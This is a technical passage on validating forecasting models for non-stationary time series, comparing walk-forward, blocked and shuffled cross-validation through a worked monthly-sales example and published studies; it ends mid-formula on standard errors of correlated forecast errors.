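# Evaluating forecasting models on non-stationary time series: walk-forward validation, blocked cross-validation and leakage

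## What a forecasting test is meant to estimate

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity in the order they occurred, such as a city's hourly temperature, a shop's monthly sales or a share's closing prices. A forecasting model uses the values up to some moment to predict a later one. People who rely on the model want to know how large its errors will be, but nobody can measure those errors before the later values occur. A forecaster can estimate them by hiding part of the existing record, having the model predict the hidden part, and measuring the error.

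Testing a model on held-out data is routine in much of machine learning but harder in forecasting. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) attributes the difficulty to dependence between neighbouring values and to changes in how a series behaves over time, which are common. Forecasters can hold out scattered examples (random cross-validation), a continuous stretch from anywhere in the record (blocked cross-validation), or always the period after the training data (walk-forward validation). Before comparing these methods, it helps to define exactly what they are all meant to estimate.

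### From a series to rows

A shop has ten years of monthly sales data, or 120 values. At the end of each month, the forecaster wants to predict sales three months later. The forecast origin is the last month whose data the forecast may use. The horizon, H, is the number of steps from the origin to the predicted month, so here H = 3. The model's inputs are the six most recent values, including the origin's. Forecasters call these values lags and write p for their number, so p = 6.

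To train the model, the forecaster cuts the series into rows. Each row pairs six consecutive values with the value three months after the last of them.

| Origin | Inputs (months) | Target (month) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 to 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 to 7 | 10 |
| … | … | … |
| 117 | 112 to 117 | 120 |

The first possible origin is month 6, since a row needs six inputs, and the last is month 117, since the target of any later origin would fall beyond the record. That leaves 112 rows. In general, a series of n values gives n − p − H + 1 rows. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, call this construction time-delay embedding and note that it assumes nothing further back than p steps matters. Any regression method, such as linear regression, a random forest or a neural network, can then learn the map from inputs to target.

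The usual penalty for a wrong forecast is the squared error, the square of the difference between the actual and predicted values. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error over the held-out rows, so it has the same units as the series. For example, errors of 1, −2 and 4 have squares of 1, 4 and 16, which average 7. The RMSE is therefore about 2.6, and most of it comes from the error of 4.

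An RMSE means little without a benchmark. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend comparing against at least the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. On a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus fresh noise averaging zero, no method beats the naive forecast except by luck.

The rows are divided into three sets. Training data are used to fit the model's parameters. Validation data, held out from that fitting, are used to choose settings (how many lags, how large a network, when to stop training). Test data are used to measure the error once every choice is final. Training data are kept separate from the other two sets because their noise shapes the fitted model. If the model is scored on the same data, that noise also enters the score, and the model looks better than it will on any other data. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of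 Stability*, credits the psychologist Larson with noting this problem in 1931.

If we try fifty settings and keep the one with the lowest validation error, that error is low partly because of luck with that particular validation block, so it is too optimistic to report. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) classifies data used to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep as development data, even if no parameters were fitted to them.

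### Stationary series and four departures

Cerqueira and colleagues define a series as stationary if its mean, variance and autocovariances (the covariances between values a given number of steps apart) do not change over time. Hewamalage and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the joint distribution of any window of values stays the same wherever the window sits. The looser definition is enough for linear forecasts under squared error, because the best linear forecast depends only on means, variances and covariances.

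A small model makes the departures concrete. Suppose sales follow

yₜ − μ = φ (yₜ₋₁ − μ) + σ εₜ

where μ is the normal level, φ is the share of last month's deviation that carries over into this month, and σ is the size of the random shocks εₜ, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let μ = 100, φ = 0.8 and σ = 5. With these numbers fixed the series is stationary. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, built his simulated series from a fuller version of this equation, with up to five lags, and let one ingredient at a time vary.

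**The mean jumps or drifts.** If a competitor closes and μ rises from 100 to 130, a model fitted to the old years still pulls every forecast back towards 100. When the current month's value is 130, the model predicts about 115 for three months ahead.

**The link to past values changes.** μ stays at 100, but φ falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If sales are 20 above normal one month, expected sales three months later are about 10 above normal with the old φ and almost back to normal with the new one.

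**Something varies periodically.** Sales run 40 higher every December. The mean now depends on the calendar, so the series is not stationary, but the pattern comes back and a model can learn it if its inputs allow. Six lags do not: a forecast for December, made in September, has April to September as its inputs and the previous December is out of reach. (Schnaubelt's periodic case has φ rather than μ following a wave.)

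**The variance changes.** When σ triples from 5 to 15, the best forecast stays the same, but its RMSE at three months rises from about 7 to about 21. The old score now badly understates the error, even though the model is as good as before.

A lasting change of this kind, sudden or gradual, is a regime change. The December peak is not a regime change, and neither is a random walk. A random walk follows one unchanging rule but is still non-stationary, because its variance grows with every step. Taking the differences between consecutive values makes a random walk stationary, but it does not undo a change in φ.

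### Dependence and change are separate troubles

A forecasting test uses held-out past data in place of future data. Held-out data can serve as new data if they are independent of the training data and have the same distribution (Arlot and Celisse, 2009, *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*). A time series can violate either condition, and each violation harms the test in a different way.

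Observations in a time series usually depend on one another. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (Otto, Fassò and Maranzano, 2024) gives the example of outdoor temperature, which is closer now to its value an hour ago than to its value two days ago. The rows built from a series also overlap. In the 120-month record, the rows with origins 50 and 51 share five of their six inputs, and the target of the first (month 53) is also an input in the six rows with origins 53 to 58. If we hold out the row with origin 50 and train on its neighbours, the training data already contain some of its values, so its error can be too low.

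Dependence also means that 112 rows carry less information than 112 unrelated examples would. Baygin and colleagues make the same point with brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people count as only 30 cases if the claim is about new people. Even a stationary series has this problem, and the natural remedy is to leave a gap between the training rows and the held-out ones.

In the reverse case, the series changes but there is no dependence between months. Each month's sales are drawn with a standard deviation of 5, around a mean of 100 for the first 90 months and 130 for the last 30. A crude model forecasts the average of its training data. If the held-out months are chosen at random, the training and test sets contain about the same mix of old and new months. The model predicts about 107.5, and its RMSE on the held-out months is about 14. If the new level holds, its RMSE on future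 months will be about 23. The test underestimates the future error by about 9 even though the held-out months are independent of the training months, so a gap between the two sets would not have helped.

Leaving a gap between the training and test data to reduce dependence can worsen the problems caused by non-stationarity. The gap removes the training rows closest in time to the test, which are often the most relevant ones when the process drifts.

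### The target

The textbook target of validation is the model's average loss on fresh draws from the distribution that produced its training data. Schnaubelt points out that this definition no longer fits a series whose process evolves, since there is no longer one such distribution. He replaces it with the expected error on unobserved future data:

L = expected loss, after the end of the record, of the model trained on the whole record.

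In the running example, that is the model fitted to all 112 rows. Its first forecast with the complete record has its origin at month 120 and uses months 115 to 120 to predict month 123.

Every validation scheme fits other models to fewer rows, scores them and discards them, without testing the final model itself. The score therefore mainly describes the method (the algorithm and its settings) and applies to the final model only by extension. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data in hand from the average error of models that the same method would produce on many training sets of that size. For ordinary least-squares regression with normal, constant-variance noise, they prove that, given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the error of the model in hand. It is a better estimate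 of the average error. The same holds for a single split into training and test data.

*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) likewise treats cross-validation as a way to evaluate a modelling strategy, though it finds that the scores can still help improve an estimate for one particular model. Both works concern independent observations. For a time series, the "many training sets" are different histories the process might have produced, and outside a simulation a forecaster observes only one of them.

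To test a scheme, researchers hold out the end of each series, the last 20 percent in Schnaubelt's study and the last 30 percent in that of Cerqueira and colleagues. They run the scheme on the earlier part alone, then retrain the model on all of that part and record its loss on the held-out data. The estimate error is the scheme's estimate minus this held-out loss. A positive error means the estimate was too pessimistic, and a negative error means it was too optimistic. The held-out loss itself only approximates L, because it is measured on one finite stretch of one possible future, so some of the estimate error is noise that no scheme could have removed.

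### Bias, variance and the purpose of the score

Over many series a scheme produces many estimate errors, and their mean square splits exactly in two:

mean of (estimate error)² = (mean estimate error)² + variance of the estimate error.

The first term is the squared bias. Suppose one scheme has estimate errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2 on four series, and another has −3, −1, 1 and 3. The first has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean square error is 4. The second has no bias and a variance of 5, so its mean square error is 5. The two schemes have similar mean square errors even though they fail in different ways.

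Bias has several sources, and they can make the estimated error too high or too low. Validation models train on less data than the final model, which usually makes them worse and the estimate pessimistic. For independent data, Arlot and Celisse show that the bias is exactly the difference between the method's expected error at the smaller training size and at the full one. Choosing settings by a score and then reusing that score as the estimate makes it optimistic. A changing process can bias the estimate in either direction. When Schnaubelt let the autoregressive coefficients (the φ of the small model) shrink steadily, the average estimate from each of the eight schemes he tried was too low for a linear model. The series became less predictable over time, so every held-out value came from a period that was easier to predict than the future.

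Variance comes from chance in the held-out values and in the fit, and it is hard to estimate from the spread of errors within a single validation run. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Intervals built from that spread should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time, but they missed it 31 percent of the time. Each observation is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds (the separate divisions into training and held-out data) are correlated, and the usual formula does not account for this correlation.

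How much either component matters depends on what the score is for. *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (Wager, 2019) distinguishes assessment, which estimates how large a model's errors will be, from selection, which identifies the model with the smaller error. A company deciding whether to buy a forecasting tool needs assessment, while a forecaster choosing between two models needs only selection. Suppose two models have true RMSEs of 10 and 12, and a validation scheme underestimates both by 3, giving 7 and 9. The forecaster would still pick the right model, but a company relying on either estimate would expect smaller errors than it will get.

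Wager's simulation shows how much the two uses can differ. He compared random forests with boosting, another method built on decision trees, on 1,600 independent observations, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Forests were clearly more accurate on new data. Across all the repetitions, the two methods' cross-validation scores were almost indistinguishable. Within each repetition, however, forests consistently scored better than boosting, because most of the noise was common to both methods and cancelled when one score was subtracted from the other.

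Schnaubelt's rule of thumb is that assessing a model calls for low bias, while selecting among models calls for low variance. Wager's result suggests that variance shared by the candidates is also harmless to selection, and that the harm comes from whatever differs between them. Lei notes, however, that even with independent data, standard cross-validation between the right linear model and the same model with a superfluous input can choose the wrong one with a probability that does not vanish as the data grow.

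When a series changes, the estimate error may not be the same for every model. In the example of independent monthly draws around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, a model that forecasts the long-run average has an RMSE of about 5 on a calm record, against 7 for the naive forecast. Suppose the mean jumps to 130 just after the record ends. Once the naive forecast has data from the new level to repeat, its RMSE returns to 7, while that of a model still forecasting the old average is about 30. The estimate error is roughly −25 for the long-run average and zero for the naive forecast, so choosing by validation score gives the wrong model.

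## Random splits and when they are valid

Random k-fold cross-validation is the usual way to validate a model when the order of the data does not matter. The forecaster shuffles the rows, splits them into k groups of nearly equal size and holds out each group once. For the shop's 112 rows and k = 10, the procedure is as follows.

1. Shuffle the rows and deal them into ten groups, eight of 11 rows and two of 12.
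2. Set one group aside and fit the model to the other nine, which together have 100 or 101 rows.
3. Predict the target of every row in the group set aside, and record the squared errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other groups, then average all 112 squared errors.

Each pass through steps 2 and 3 is one fold. In symbols, the score is

CV = (1/n) Σⱼ Σ (yᵢ − fⱼ(xᵢ))²

where the inner sum runs over the rows i in group j, xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and target of row i, and fⱼ is the model fitted without group j. The square root of CV is an RMSE. If k equals n, every row is a group of its own, and the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

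Ten-fold cross-validation makes efficient use of the data. It tests every row once and trains each model on nine tenths of the rows, so the validation models are nearly as good as the final one. A single test on the last 20 percent of the shop's rows would yield 22 errors, all from the same two years, while cross-validation yields 112 from the whole decade. Christoph Bergmeir, who wrote the cross-validation section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, considers this most valuable when data are limited. Hewamalage and colleagues, including Bergmeir, recommend k-fold cross-validation for short series on similar grounds, provided that the forecaster deals with non-stationarity and with correlation in the errors. In a short series, the earliest folds of walk-forward validation have very little data to train on.

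However, shuffling changes the task. In a real forecast, the target is H steps after the last known value, whereas a randomly held-out value usually has known values on both sides.

### A random walk, shuffled

Suppose a random walk has independent steps, each with variance s², and a predictor copies the known value nearest in time. A nearest-neighbour regression with the date as its only input does exactly this, and a deep decision tree given the date comes close.

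If the forecaster holds out month 60 alone, months 59 and 61 stay in the training data. The predictor uses the value of one of them, so its error is a single step, with variance s². In ten-fold cross-validation, both neighbours are held out with month 60 about 1% of the time, which raises the average error variance only to about 1.01 s².

When the record ends at month 120, the nearest known value to month 132 is twelve independent steps away. The variances of those steps add, so copying that value gives an error variance of 12 s². At a horizon of H months the error variance is H·s², compared with s² in the shuffled test. The shuffled test therefore understates the RMSE by a factor of √H, which is about 1.7 at three months and 3.5 at twelve. A longer record does not reduce this gap, because neither variance depends on the record's length.

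The shuffled test can also mislead a forecaster who only wants to choose between models. A predictor that averages the two neighbours of a held-out month has an error variance of s²/2, half that of the copying rule, so it scores much better on this test. But at the end of the record, where only the earlier neighbour is available, both predictors repeat the last known value and so make identical forecasts.

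The same thing happens in a stationary series as in a random walk. For the stationary version of the shop's monthly sales from the previous section, with φ = 0.8 and σ = 5, the copying rule has an RMSE of about 5.3 when single months are missing and about 11.4 at twelve months ahead.

### When correlation does no harm

Shuffling can be valid even when the data are correlated. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) gives a criterion for when standard cross-validation suits such data, and a correction for when it does not. Under squared error, the correction adds to the score twice the difference between two covariances, both conditional on the inputs. The difference is the average covariance between held-out values and their predictions, minus the covariance between a future value and its forecast.

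For the copying rule on the stationary sales series, the correction recovers the true RMSE of 11.4. Sales in adjacent months have a covariance of about 55.6, and sales twelve months apart have a covariance of about 4.8. Adding twice the difference, 101.6, to the shuffled test's mean squared error of 27.8 gives about 129.3, whose square root is 11.4. The covariances are known here because the series is invented, but with real data the forecaster has to estimate them.

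No correction is necessary if a held-out row and the remaining rows have the same joint distribution as a future row and its training data. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) shows that this condition is sufficient for any loss function, not just squared error. The training data may therefore contain information about a held-out row, as long as they contain equally much about a future one. The copying rule falls far short of this condition because its nearest known value is one step away in validation and twelve steps away in use.

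### The case for shuffling autoregressive rows

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argued that the way people usually forecast with machine learning makes standard k-fold cross-validation possible after all. The set-up is the table of lagged values from the previous section, with H = 1. Bergmeir (2013), in *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting*, a doctoral thesis, writes it as an equation equivalent to

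yₜ = F(yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋ₚ) + εₜ

where F is an unknown function and the errors εₜ are independent draws from one distribution. Bergmeir's point there is that a good F leaves nothing in the errors that could help a forecast.

The 2018 argument has four premises: the process is stationary; the model is purely autoregressive, so its only inputs are the p lags in the row; those lags include every lag that matters; and the errors are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence.

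To see why the result follows, take a held-out row with inputs x, target y and error ε, and let f be the model fitted to the other rows. Its squared error splits into three parts:

(y − f(x))² = ε² + (F(x) − f(x))² + 2ε(F(x) − f(x))

No model can reduce the noise term, ε², and in a stationary process its average is the same in the future as in the past. The misfit term, (F(x) − f(x))², is the squared difference between the fitted function and the true one. Its average also stays the same, because future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones.

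That leaves the cross term, 2ε(F(x) − f(x)). In a real forecast it averages zero, because the next month's shock cannot have influenced a model trained before it. In a shuffled test it might not, because errors in neighbouring months may be alike. A model trained on those neighbours can then fit part of the held-out error, which moves its prediction towards the held-out value. This makes the cross term negative on average and the score too low. If the errors are uncorrelated, this cannot happen. The rows still share inputs, but a forecaster would know those values anyway. As Hewamalage and colleagues put it, filling in a missing value in the middle of the series is then no different from predicting the next one.

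However, Lusompa (2025) shows in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* that uncorrelated errors don't quite make cross-validation safe, contrary to a view that goes back to Burman and Nolan (1992). The counterexample is a first-order autoregression, yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where ρ is between −1 and 1 but not zero, and the errors average zero whatever the earlier errors were. The candidate model has exactly the right form.

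If the row whose target is month 60 is held out, sales in month 60 are still in the training data as the input of the row for month 61, and they affect sales in every later month. The fitted coefficient therefore depends on the shock of month 60, and the cross term is generally not zero. The last row is an exception because nothing comes after it. A held-out target is usually an input to a training row, which a future target never is, so the joint distribution of the training data and the target differs between the two cases.

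According to Lusompa, the 2018 proof assumes that the cross term is approximately zero and instead addresses how correlated errors affect the variance of the fitted model. The bias can also differ between candidate models, so it can change which one scores best.

Lusompa's note proves that the bias exists but does not estimate its size, so it is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. It disappears as the series grows, because the fitted coefficient converges to a constant that does not depend on any single shock. It seems fair to treat the 2018 result as an approximation that improves with series length, and to be more careful with it when two candidate models score almost the same.

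### What breaks without each premise

When a series is not stationary, the noise and the misfit no longer carry over to the future, as in the earlier example where mean sales jump from 100 to 130. Cerqueira and colleagues found random cross-validation to be among the worst schemes on non-stationary series. But some kinds of non-stationarity can be removed. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a forecaster can predict a fixed trend or seasonal pattern separately and cross-validate a model of the remainder, if that is stationary.

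A random split can leak the held-out value to a model that is not purely autoregressive. Adding the date as an input is enough to bring back the copying rule. Adding a running total of customers since the shop opened has the same effect, because the total rises every month and so identifies the date. Other models cannot run on shuffled data at all. Exponential smoothing keeps a running weighted average of past values, and recurrent neural networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, so both must process the series in order. Random gaps in the series interrupt this process, and Hewamalage and colleagues regard walk-forward validation as the only feasible choice for such models.

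If a model omits a lag that matters, its errors contain the missing information and become correlated. In the stationary sales series, only the previous month matters. Suppose the forecaster omits it and predicts the average of the training months instead. High months cluster together, so when the forecaster holds out a high month, its high neighbours remain in the training set and pull the average up towards it. Over 120 months, leave-one-out cross-validation gives an RMSE of about 8.1 on average, while the true RMSE is about 8.4 for the next month and 8.6 for months far ahead. Cross-validation therefore slightly understates the error of a model that is already poor, since including the missing lag would reduce the RMSE to about 5.

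The understatement is small here because any one neighbour has very little influence on an average over 119 months. Neighbours can influence flexible models much more, and the copying rule is the extreme case because it takes its whole prediction from one neighbour.

Errors can also be correlated when no lag is missing, most often because the horizon is longer than one step. When the shop forecasts three months ahead, even a perfect model's error combines three monthly shocks. Forecasts made one month apart share two of those shocks, and with φ = 0.8 their errors have a correlation of 0.64. For forecasts made two months apart, the correlation is 0.31. The argument for shuffling therefore applies to next-month forecasts but not to the three-month forecasts that the shop wants. The forecaster could cross-validate a one-month model and apply it three times in a row, but the score would still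 measure only the one-month error.

### Simulations on stationary series

Shuffled splits have performed better in experiments on stationary series than the theory might suggest. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six ways of selecting models, some based on cross-validation and some on the last part of the series, using four forecasting methods on synthetic and real data. They found that the theoretical flaws of cross-validation had no practical consequences and that it led to more robust model selection. They still recommended holding out contiguous blocks, which uses all the data and avoids the theoretical problems.

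Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo tested their argument on three artificial processes and generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each. One process was autoregressive with three lags. Another was a moving average, in which each value mixes the current shock with the previous one. The third was a seasonal process fitted to monthly accidental deaths in the United States, in which the value twelve months earlier matters. When the model was correctly specified, cross-validation consistently estimated the error more accurately than a single test on the end of the series. It also compared well with a version of cross-validation that drops the training rows close to each held-out row.

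The proviso matters because a forecaster with real data does not know the right specification. If a misspecified model leaves correlation in its errors, its cross-validation score can be too low.

Cerqueira and colleagues also object that the comparison was unfair. Cross-validation averaged over several held-out groups, while the method it was compared with used only one test period, so anything unusual about that period directly affected its estimate. They repeated the simulation with the same three processes, the same number and length of series, and eleven validation schemes, including several that test on more than one later period. For each series, they ranked the schemes by the absolute error of their estimates. The forecasting model was a set of regression rules with five lags as inputs.

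| Process | Are five lags enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, three lags | Yes | Walk-forward validation with a gap ranked best and the single last-block test worst; repeated holdout beat every form of cross-validation |
| Moving average | Approximately | The cross-validation schemes ranked best and walk-forward validation worst |
| Seasonal | No, month 12 is out of reach | Average ranks were close together and varied widely between series |

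Cross-validation generally beat the single last-block test on all three processes, which agrees with the 2018 result. It did not consistently beat schemes that respect time order and test more than once. Several of these schemes did better even on the three-lag process, where the model has every lag it needs and shuffling should work best. Much of cross-validation's advantage in the 2018 result may therefore have come from averaging over many tests, with shuffling adding little. Ranks do not show how large the differences are, so some may be too small to matter.

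The repeated experiment also casts doubt on the idea that cross-validation is especially useful for short series. Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of the artificial series from 100 to 3,000 values and saw no noticeable effect on the schemes' accuracy.

### Checking the residuals

Of the four premises, the absence of correlation in the errors is the easiest to check, since the model's own residuals (actual minus predicted values) stand in for them. The usual tool is the Ljung–Box test. It computes the correlation r_d between residuals d steps apart, for each d from 1 to some limit m, and combines them into

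Q = n(n + 2) Σ r_d² / (n − d)

If the errors are uncorrelated, Q averages about m. With m = 24 it exceeds 36.4 only 5 percent of the time.

In *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman document an R function that runs the cross-validation and the test together, with ten folds and 24 lags by default. They say forecasters should not use the cross-validated error if the test is significant, because the model is probably underfitting and the error may be too low. For the model that predicts the average of past sales, residuals one month apart have a correlation of about 0.8. That term alone adds about 79 to Q, so the test would easily detect the missing lag.

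Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a significant result is useful in any case, because correlation left in the residuals means the model could be improved, perhaps by adding lags. Too many lags are less of a problem for the check than too few, because an overfitted model leaves no correlation in the residuals and its poor predictions increase the held-out errors that cross-validation measures.

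Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the only real correlation among 120 residuals is 0.15, between adjacent months, it adds less than 3 to a statistic that averages 24 by chance, so the test will usually miss it. At longer horizons, such as the shop's three-month forecasts, even a perfect model would tend to fail the test because its errors share shocks, and adding lags would not fix this.

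## Walk-forward validation

Walk-forward validation keeps the data in time order, so it can test the shop's three-month forecasts, for which the argument for shuffling fails. The forecaster picks a month in the record, fits the model to the data available at that time, and forecasts the months that follow. They then repeat this from later months.

1. Choose the first test origin, a, and the number of origins in each test block, s.
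2. Fit the model to the rows whose targets had occurred by month a.
3. Forecast from each of the s origins in the block, giving the model the latest p values each time, and record the errors.
4. Move a forward by s months and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the record runs out.
5. Combine the errors into one score.

Schnaubelt traces walk-forward validation to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (Armstrong and Grohman, 1972), which compared three ways of forecasting air travel in the United States. Armstrong and Grohman used data through 1962 to forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the 1963 figures, forecast 1964 to 1968, and so on until they had 21 forecasts from each method. An econometric model was wrong by 5.8 percent on average, an extrapolation of past growth by 19.3 percent, and Federal Aviation Administration experts by 28.1 percent.

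Makridakis's *Sliding simulation* (1990) used repeated tests of this kind to choose a forecasting method separately for each horizon. Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000), the standard review of the options, recommended moving the forecast origin, re-estimating the model's coefficients as it moves, and testing on several periods.

### The 120-month example

Suppose the shop's first test origin is month 72 and each block covers a year of origins. At month 72 the shop knows its sales through that month, so the latest row it can train on has origin 69 and target month 72. The forecaster leaves out the rows with origins 70 and 71 because their targets, months 73 and 74, are still in the future. In general, the forecaster leaves out H − 1 rows before each test block, so a one-month forecast needs no gap.

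| Fold | Test origins | Target months | Expanding window: training origins | Sliding window: training origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–83 | 75–86 | 6–69 (64 rows) | 6–69 (64 rows) |
| 2 | 84–95 | 87–98 | 6–81 (76 rows) | 18–81 (64 rows) |
| 3 | 96–107 | 99–110 | 6–93 (88 rows) | 30–93 (64 rows) |
| 4 | 108–117 | 111–120 | 6–105 (100 rows) | 42–105 (64 rows) |

The four blocks contain 46 test rows. The last block has only ten because the record has no targets after month 120.

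Within a block, the model's coefficients stay fixed while its inputs move forward. The forecast from month 83 uses sales from months 78 to 83, but the coefficients were estimated from data ending in month 72. Some test inputs are also training targets, as they would be in a real forecast.

### Six forward-only schemes

The other forward-only schemes differ in which rows they use for training and testing. In the formulas below, each row is labelled by its origin, so the rows run from p to n − H. The first test origin in fold i is aᵢ, and m is the number of rows in a fixed-length training window. For schemes that move forward in regular blocks, aᵢ = a₁ + (i − 1)s.

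| Scheme | Training rows | Test rows |
|---|---|---|
| Last-block holdout (one fold) | p to a − H | a to n − H |
| Expanding window | p to aᵢ − H | aᵢ to aᵢ + s − 1 |
| Sliding window | aᵢ − H − m + 1 to aᵢ − H | aᵢ to aᵢ + s − 1 |
| Rolling origin | p to aᵢ − H | aᵢ to n − H |
| Repeated holdout | aᵢ − H − m + 1 to aᵢ − H, with aᵢ drawn at random | aᵢ to aᵢ + v − 1, for a test length v |
| Test-then-train | p to t − H | t alone, for every t from a₁ to n − H |

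In regular blocks, the final block ends at n − H even if that makes it shorter than s.

Last-block holdout requires the least computation because it fits only one model, but it relies on a single test period. With a = 108, it is the same as the fourth fold of the expanding window.

The rolling origin tests each model on all later data. In the shop's case, the four folds have 46, 34, 22 and 10 test rows. Schnaubelt considers this an advantage because the most recent months, which may resemble the future most closely, appear in several folds. The drawback is that old models also forecast recent months. The model fitted at month 72 is still in use at origin 117, almost four years later. Many forecasters use "rolling origin" more broadly, for any scheme in which the origin moves.

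Repeated holdout draws its origins at random, so its test periods can overlap, and some months may never appear in a test. The forecaster can draw as many origins as computing resources allow. Test-then-train (prequential) evaluation is common for streaming data. The forecaster tests the model on each new row, then adds that row to the training data. A three-month horizon adds a delay, because the target for the forecast from month 72 is not known until month 75. If the forecaster refits the model from scratch each time, this is an expanding window with s = 1, but many models for streaming data instead make a small adjustment for each new row.

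A forecaster can also combine two schemes, using the first three folds to choose settings and keeping the fourth as a test block. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) followed this pattern with about 3.88 million one-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. They tuned six regression models and a physics-based baseline under three time-ordered schemes, then tested them all on the same later stretch of data, which made the tuning schemes directly comparable.

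### How much data to start with

An early first origin gives more test rows but worse models. If the shop started testing at month 36, it would have 82 test rows, but the first model would train on only 28. Starting at month 96 would give the first model 88 training rows and leave 22 for testing.

A short training period increases forecast error more for some models than for others. A linear regression on six lags has seven coefficients. If the errors are independent, estimating them from m rows adds roughly 7/m of the noise variance to the mean squared error. That is 25 percent with 28 rows, 11 percent with 64 and 8 percent with 88. A neural network with thousands of weights may need much more data before its scores are informative.

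The test period should also cover every season, which is why Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, used a full year of test data. If the shop's record begins in January, its fourth block has targets only from March to December, so a last-block holdout would not test the model on January or February.

### Expanding or sliding window

A sliding window discards old data, which helps if those data no longer resemble the present. In the earlier example, independent monthly sales jump from an average of 100 to 130 after month 90, and the model forecasts the average of its training targets. In the fourth fold, 18 of the 100 training targets in the expanding window come from the new level, so the model forecasts 105.4, with an RMSE of about 25. The 64-row sliding window does little better, with a forecast of 108.4 and an RMSE of 22. A 24-row window would forecast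 122.5, with an RMSE of about 9.

If the level had never changed, the 24-row window would have raised this simple model's RMSE only slightly, from 5.02 to 5.10. A short window increases error more for a model with more coefficients. By the same rough rule as before, the seven-coefficient regression would add 29 percent of the noise variance with 24 rows, compared with 7 percent with 100.

Economists have debated the choice for decades. Schnaubelt cites Swanson and White's 1997 case for dropping older, less relevant observations. Giannellis, Hall and Kouretas (2025), in *Policymaking in periods of structural changes and structural breaks*, suggest that rolling (sliding) windows may be sensible again because the shocks of the early 2020s made macroeconomic series such as inflation non-stationary.

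The window length is a setting like any other, so the best score among many lengths is too optimistic. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn of this problem and propose tests that account for a wide range of window sizes. They also note that the usual tests may fail to detect real predictive ability.

The forecaster should train the final model with the same type of window used in validation. If the shop tests a 64-row sliding window, it should train its final model on the rows with origins 54 to 117. The sliding-window score would not apply to a model trained on all 112 rows, because that is a different method.

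### How often to forecast and how often to retrain

In walk-forward validation, the step is the time between consecutive forecast origins, and the retraining interval is the time between consecutive fits. The shop's example has a step of one month and a retraining interval of 12 months, so it needs four fits for 46 forecasts. Retraining every month would need 46 fits, with training sets growing from 64 to 109 rows.

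A small step yields more test forecasts from the same record, and it adds little computation if the forecaster doesn't retrain each time. Retraining large models takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to know how much it improves accuracy. Zanotti tested this with ten global models, which are single models fitted to many series at once. He used 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. The step was always one day or one week, while the retraining interval ranged from one week to a year.

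Without retraining during the test year, every model except CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, lost less than 5 percent of its accuracy. On the weekly data, less frequent retraining improved accuracy. Zanotti attributes this to demand patterns that stayed stable in both datasets, so the results don't show that a forecaster can skip retraining after a regime change. In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) had already argued that updating models of single series at every review may not matter in practice, while adding cost and instability.

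The instability matters because a company may have already ordered stock based on an earlier forecast. Each retraining can change the forecast for the same future date, even when the new data add little information. In a second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti found that less frequent retraining preserved forecast stability and often improved it. A forecaster can measure these revisions in the same walk-forward run by comparing forecasts for the same month from successive origins, which requires forecasts at more than one horizon.

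### Averaging over folds or over forecasts

Suppose the shop's four folds have mean squared errors of 36, 49, 64 and 144. Averaging over the folds gives 73.3, or an RMSE of 8.6. Averaging over all 46 forecasts gives 70.2, or an RMSE of 8.4, which is lower because the worst fold has only ten rows. Averaging the four folds' RMSEs (6, 7, 8 and 12) gives 8.25.

The differences are small here because the folds are nearly equal in size, but they are much larger under the rolling origin. A forecast origin in the last block appears in all four folds, and one in the first block appears in only one. Averaging over forecasts gives the later origin four times the weight of the earlier one. Averaging over folds gives it nine times the weight, because it also belongs to the smallest fold.

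Averaging over forecasts makes sense when every forecast matters equally to the user. Averaging over folds, as in Schnaubelt's formula, gives each test period the same weight regardless of its length. Either is defensible if the forecaster chooses it in advance and uses it for every model.

### Why nearby errors are correlated

The 46 errors in the shop's test are not independent, because three-month forecasts from neighbouring origins share monthly shocks. Forecasts in the same block also share one fitted model, so if that model's average is too high, all of its forecasts tend to be too high.

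The naive standard error of the mean squared error divides the standard deviation of the squared errors by √N, where N is the number of forecasts. This is too small when the squared errors are positively correlated. The usual correction adds their covariances:

SE² = (1/N) [c₀ + 2 Σ w_d c_d], summed over d from 1 to B

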